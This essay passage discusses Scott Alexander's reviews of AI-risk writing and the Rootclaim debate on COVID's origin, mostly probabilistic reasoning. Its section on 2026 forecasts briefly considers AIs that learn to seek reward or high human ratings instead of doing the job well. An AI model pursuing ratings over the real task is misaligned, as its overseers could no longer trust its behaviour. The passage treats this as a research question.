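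In September 2025 Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the general public. *Contra Collier on IABIED* credits him with doing a reasonable job of exploring his disagreements with the book without losing track of the big picture. This was a different task from his work in 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares had already simplified their argument, and people could read it for themselves, so they needed a reviewer more to evaluate it than to explain it.

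Simplifying causes problems for the authors too. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds the book more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises that they don't fully explain. A commenter on Transformer's review of the book answered complaints about neglected topics by saying that it is hard to address everything in 233 pages, and pointed to the longer discussions on the book's website. Readers of the book, like readers of the dialogues, may therefore have to choose between a short version with gaps and a very long one.

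In the comments under the 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten, readers argue about whether a machine without free will could be dangerous, whether very high intelligence brings power, and whether countries would keep a treaty on AI. Their starting point is very different from that of Ngo and Yudkowsky, who had largely accepted before their debate began that such a machine could be dangerous and that very high intelligence brings power.

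### The forecasts in 2026

In the 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected that people trying to train really effective minds would probably create agents by accident. People now widely use AI models as agents, so in at least one sense tools no longer dominate. But companies built these agents on purpose, because an AI that does a job is more useful than one that only describes how to do it. This fits the simplest objection to relying on tools, that somebody else will build an agent anyway, but it doesn't show whether a system meant to remain a tool would have become an agent by itself.

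It also doesn't settle much between Ngo and Yudkowsky. A model that plans and carries out a programming job is an agent in Alexander's sense, but not clearly in Ngo's, which is about pursuing large goals over long periods. Successes in mathematics don't settle it either. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many other white-collar jobs while still falling short of general intelligence, and he thought Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that his view allowed for an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world ended, but not for one designing nanomachines.

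How developers train agents may matter more than how many agents there are. Ngo was reassured that GPT-3 had learned to reason without first practising tasks in complex environments, and said he would have been significantly less optimistic otherwise. In the write-up, he put most of his probability of catastrophe on AGIs that learn mainly through open-ended reinforcement learning, or trial and error without a bounded task. Today's agents generally learn from text first and then practise on tasks with rewards, so their training falls somewhere between the case that reassured him and the one that worried him.

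Alexander also forecast that the dangerous AIs of the future would probably be "some kind of reward-seeking agent". This is narrower than his explanation earlier in the review, where a chess program might learn to seek reward but might equally learn to seek boards with more white pieces than black. Training with rewards doesn't by itself make an AI seek them. Ngo raised nearly the same distinction in the dialogue when he asked whether Yudkowsky was worried specifically about AIs that learn to get high ratings from people, or about anything that happens to go along with good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky moved on to another point.

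The spread of agents can't show whether an AI wants a high rating or wants to do the job well, because in ordinary work both aims mostly lead to the same behavior. Telling them apart requires a case where the two aims conflict and the AI knows they do.

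## How the 2024 review weighs the Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID

Yudkowsky and Ngo gave almost no probabilities. In the COVID debate, much of the disagreement was about how to calculate them.

Since 2016, Saar Wilf has been developing Rootclaim, a method for answering disputed questions by Bayesian calculation. He offers to bet $100,000 on any answer that he and his team publish. The bet is meant to show that probabilistic reasoning beats ordinary human reasoning on the same evidence. One of Rootclaim's answers was that COVID came from a lab leak. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, took the bet in a comment thread on Alexander's blog, although the stake was a large part of his net worth.

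They agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions and ran to about 15 hours of video. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin replaced Wilf in the second session, on viral genetics. The judges wrote separate verdicts, and both chose zoonosis.

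### How Alexander rearranges the debate

Alexander's review turns each session into a series of short speeches under the speakers' first names. Each speech collects one side's claims on a topic, and the next one answers them. He takes the argument about COVID's two earliest lineages out of the genetics session because he found it confusing to mix with the rest, and he leaves the dispute about probabilities until after the verdict. Readers therefore go through the evidence without knowing who won, but they read Wilf's complaints about how it was weighed after learning that he lost, which can easily make the complaints sound like excuses.

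Alexander wrote most of the wording of the speeches himself, although they look like a transcript, and this caused at least one mistake. Connor Reed, a British man living in Wuhan, said he had caught COVID in November 2019, before the first confirmed case. In Alexander's retelling, Miller dismissed the story partly because Reed's cat couldn't have caught the virus. The commenter Gwern pointed out that cats often catch it and wondered how far to trust Miller's other claims. Alexander then explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that he had misquoted Miller, who had said only that cats very rarely die of it.

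Alexander also put both sides' probabilities into one table. After the verdict he added the judges' figures, then his own and those of Daniel Filan, who had watched the debate. Combining the figures was difficult because everyone had divided up the evidence differently. He argued with Miller about whether the table counted the same consideration twice, and he warns readers that he has probably made a mistake.

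### Priors and Bayes factors

A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence in question. It is easiest to work with as odds. Each piece of evidence then has a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factors gives the new odds:

new odds = prior odds × first Bayes factor × second Bayes factor × …

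Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020), which predates the debate, shows how this works. It starts with a 78% chance of ordinary zoonosis and a 0.7% chance that an engineered virus escaped by accident, or about 110 to 1 in favour of zoonosis. The location then multiplies the odds of a lab escape by 20, because Wuhan has one of the few laboratories that alter viruses to study how they might become more dangerous. Of the other eight factors, six also favour the lab and two favour zoonosis, and none changes the odds by more than a factor of 8. Together the nine multiply the odds by about 3,200, which turns 110 to 1 against a lab escape into roughly 28 to 1 in its favour.

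Many modest factors, multiplied together, can therefore outweigh a very lopsided prior. But multiplying them is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, or if the analyst judges each one in light of those already counted.

### The market cluster

The first five confirmed patients were vendors at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, and about half of the first 40 had some link to it. The market also sold raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Miller argued that a zoonotic outbreak would naturally start in such a place, but that a lab leak could surface anywhere in the city. About one in 10,000 people in Wuhan was a vendor at the market, so he estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a lab leak would first show up there.

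That number depends on what we compare the market with. Miller also noted that the market ranked only about 1,600th among Wuhan locations by check-ins on the social network Weibo, which would make the chance less than one in 1,600. Wilf replied that people don't check in at seafood markets. He also pointed to outbreaks that began in Chinese markets when the country had almost no COVID, such as the one at Xinfadi in Beijing, where nobody was selling raccoon dogs. Miller answered that these outbreaks came from infected frozen goods.

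The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under zoonosis divided by its probability under lab leak, here one in 10,000. Alexander began with a factor of 10,000, which assumes that a zoonotic outbreak was almost certain to start at this market. Wilf persuaded him that the market offered only some of the opportunities for an animal virus to reach people in Wuhan, so Alexander put its share at a quarter and divided by 4. He then divided by another 5 to allow for errors in his own reasoning, because Wilf was so sure of the opposite view, and arrived at a factor of 500.

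With even prior odds, a factor of 500 makes zoonosis 99.8% likely, while 10,000 would make it 99.99% likely. The difference is larger when there is evidence on the other side. If the rest of the evidence favoured lab leak by a factor of 100, then 500 would leave zoonosis at 83% and 10,000 would leave it at 99%.

Wilf thinks 500 is far too high. His reply, printed in the review, puts the chance that a zoonotic outbreak would start at this market below 3%, since SARS mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. He also thinks it overconfident to put the chance under lab leak below 1%. Together these limits give a factor of at most 3. Alexander's 500 amounts to 25% divided by 0.05%, with his allowance for error included in the second number. He and Wilf therefore differ about eightfold on the chance under zoonosis and twentyfold on the chance under lab leak. The larger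 disagreement is about how likely people were to first notice an outbreak at the market, whether or not animals caused it.

### The furin cleavage site

The most striking evidence for a lab leak was in the virus's genome. The human enzyme furin cuts the virus's spike protein at a spot called the furin cleavage site, which helps the virus infect the airways. The site comes from 12 genetic letters that the virus's closest known relative doesn't have. Deigin said none of the other 1,500 or so viruses in its family has such a site. In 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and American colleagues applied for a grant to add furin cleavage sites to bat viruses.

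Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal and that the Americans were supposed to do the engineering. He also argued that an engineer would have used the standard site, because virologists would have expected this one to work poorly.

Alexander didn't think either side had worked out how surprising the virus's furin cleavage site was. A naive calculation would put the odds against a natural origin at 30,000 to 1, because the genome has about 30,000 letters and its only such insertion is in the most interesting place. This ignores the fact that a virus with a boring insertion would never have caused a pandemic, so nobody would be asking about it. To correct for this, someone would have to estimate how many chances wild viruses had to produce an interesting insertion.

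Wilf said he could have put the chance of the site evolving naturally at one in a million. To leave room for model error, he instead used a factor that the review gives as 20 in one passage and 30 in another.

### Model error

Wilf explains model error using the example of a DNA test. An innocent suspect's chance of matching the sample from a crime scene must be much higher than the one in a billion a prosecutor might cite, because laboratories make mistakes and people sometimes frame suspects.

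The same reasoning applies to the market. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that there is a 5% chance Miller's argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, 5% of leaks would first come to light at the market. The chance of the market cluster under lab leak is then at least 5% of 5%, or one in 400, and the original estimate of one in 10,000 adds little to that.

Alexander accepts this, but warns against taking it too far. If we think of 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and are only 99% sure of escaping each one, we would give a sunrise only about a 37% chance. Very strong evidence is also common in ordinary life. A cheque from the lottery company can convince someone that they won, even if their chance of winning was one in 100 million. So there is no simple rule for how much to adjust.

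Wilf's complaint about the verdict was that the two sides had adjusted differently. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he says that his cautious numbers had much less effect than Miller's extreme ones, and that judges who couldn't decide between the sides ended up with "some average of the two". The problem is easy to see with just the market and the furin site, starting from even odds and treating Wilf's one in a million as a factor of a million:

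| Figures used | Market (favours zoonosis) | Furin site (favours lab leak) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both unadjusted | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 for lab leak |
| Only the furin figure adjusted | 10,000 | 20 | 500 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Both adjusted, with Alexander's market figure | 500 | 20 | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Both adjusted, with Wilf's market figure | 3 | 20 | About 7 to 1 for lab leak |

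Wilf is right that adjusting only one side's figure is misleading. But adjusting both doesn't settle the question, because the winner then depends on whose adjustment we use.

It's also unclear how much this affected the verdict. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on his reasons before he came to a calculation, and he doubted that the calculation was an appropriate method. Van Treuren reasoned both intuitively and mathematically, and was relieved to get the same answer both ways.

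Wilf made a better point about large factors on both sides. If there is 10,000-to-1 evidence for zoonosis and 10,000-to-1 evidence for lab leak, then either a one-in-10,000 coincidence has happened, whichever is true, or, more likely, someone has made a mistake. Alexander had some large factors on both sides, and he lowered them.

### Six answers and a joke

A commenter's list of the six final results, which Alexander quotes in the follow-up post, converts to roughly these odds:

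| Analyst | Odds |
| --- | --- |
| Miller | 500 billion billion to 1 for zoonosis |
| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Van Treuren | 300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for lab leak |

These estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Alexander says the range is about 7 orders of magnitude without Miller's estimate, and a factor of 50 among the four neutral analysts. The rounded list instead gives just under 6 orders and a factor of about 80.

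Alexander concludes that Rootclaim's method doesn't work, because there is too much evidence and it's too hard to quantify. Even a factor of 50 matters when a question is close, since a factor of 16 turns 80-20 for one side into 80-20 for the other. He admits that ordinary reasoning may be no better. Two people who are each 99% sure of opposite answers differ by a factor of about 10,000, and Rootclaim's method at least shows where they disagree.

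Miller's number came from a slide that multiplied the probabilities of about twenty unlikely steps. Alexander called the slide "just awful" because it treated related unlikely events as independent. For example, scientists who choose one unusual feature for a furin site may well choose another, perhaps because they are testing unusual sites. Alexander suspected that Miller was partly trolling, but still called the 23 orders of magnitude fatal to the method.

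Alexander apologised in the follow-up on Astral Codex Ten. Miller's slide was entirely a joke. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for lab leak to show the result without any allowance for human error, and Miller had responded with even more absurd figures. Alexander let Wilf replace his figures with adjusted ones before publication, but left Miller's in because Miller hadn't asked for a change. As a result, Alexander's table compared Wilf's adjusted figures with Miller's unadjusted ones. Wilf had complained about the same kind of comparison, but this time it hurt Miller, and many readers held the numbers against him.

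The range of 23 orders of magnitude therefore provides almost no evidence about the method. The gap between Wilf and the neutral analysts is better evidence, although Wilf had money and years of work at stake. The neutral analysts did agree on the winner, but they had all watched the same debate, so their agreement wasn't an independent test.

Wilf replied that probabilistic inference is hard but far from impossible, and that the review was full of mistakes. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and see whether they independently reached similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would convince many people, but had no better idea. Even if the five agreed, their shared training could have led them to the same mistake. Alexander also suggested entering forecasting contests, which would test the method against actual outcomes.

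### Alexander's own position

Alexander was close to 50-50 before the debate and 90-10 for zoonosis after it. The 90% is his judgement rather than the result of his calculation, which gave about 95%. He says it's a coincidence that the two figures are so close. An earlier version of the calculation, with errors, gave 99.999%, and he had planned to ignore that and go on believing about 90%.

The arithmetic also depends heavily on the market. Alexander's final odds of 16 to 1 for zoonosis include the factor of 500 for the market, and with any market factor below about 31, his odds would favour lab leak. Wilf calculated that without the market, Alexander would be at 94% for lab leak.

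Alexander discloses that he received $1,000 for holding the stakes in escrow, and that he and Wilf had once discussed their own bet about vitamin D and COVID but couldn't agree on terms. He showed Wilf a draft, but because of a misunderstanding about the publication date, Wilf only had time for the short reply. In the weeks before publication, Alexander exchanged about 100 emails with Wilf and Miller and made dozens of small changes. He published when he couldn't face any more, and admits that this let some misrepresentations through.

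### Wilf's full response and what the debate left out

Wilf's full response, *COVID origins debate*, came out on 1 April 2024. In it, he regrets that Alexander apparently didn't have enough time to go into Rootclaim's analysis. His main argument is again that COVID outbreaks kept starting in seafood markets, so something about these markets must be special. He had expected the objection about frozen goods, and asked why such outbreaks didn't start in the many other places that receive frozen goods.

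Alexander answered that some did, in warehouses and on docks, and that markets have far more people. For Xinfadi he cited a Chinese investigation that found the virus on salmon still in sealed packages. He also noted that imported infections need an infected source somewhere else, and nobody has found one from before the Wuhan outbreak. This is a good reason to treat Wuhan differently from Beijing. But Wilf's examples still suggest that people are more likely to notice an outbreak at a seafood market than one would expect from the number of vendors, which makes one in 10,000 look too extreme.

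Alexander openly skipped one challenge, a 25,000-word Bayesian analysis by Michael Weissman that favours lab leak. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman later accused him of getting the Bayesian argument wrong.

Another commenter objected that the debate had neglected a simpler kind of leak, in which the laboratory released a natural virus that it had collected. Alexander quotes this objection in the follow-up but answers only the same commenter's complaint about Miller's odds. In 2020, Rootclaim had treated a leak of a natural virus as a separate hypothesis and given it 3.2%, the same as ordinary zoonosis. Such a leak would weaken both sides' arguments about the furin site, because Miller argued that no engineer would have chosen such a site and Wilf argued that an engineer had put it there. The market cluster would still count against this hypothesis, as would the lack of a close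 enough relative of COVID in the institute's published lists of viruses. But Alexander's 90-10 seems to be mainly a judgement between zoonosis and an engineered virus.

COVID's origin is still disputed. WHO (2025) said that its expert panel hadn't received much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis, though 23 of the panel's 27 original members write in *COVID's origins* (Nature) that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports zoonosis. In June 2026, the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence asserted that COVID came from a lab leak in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, but DiResta (2026) argues in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* that the documents the office released don't support its claims.
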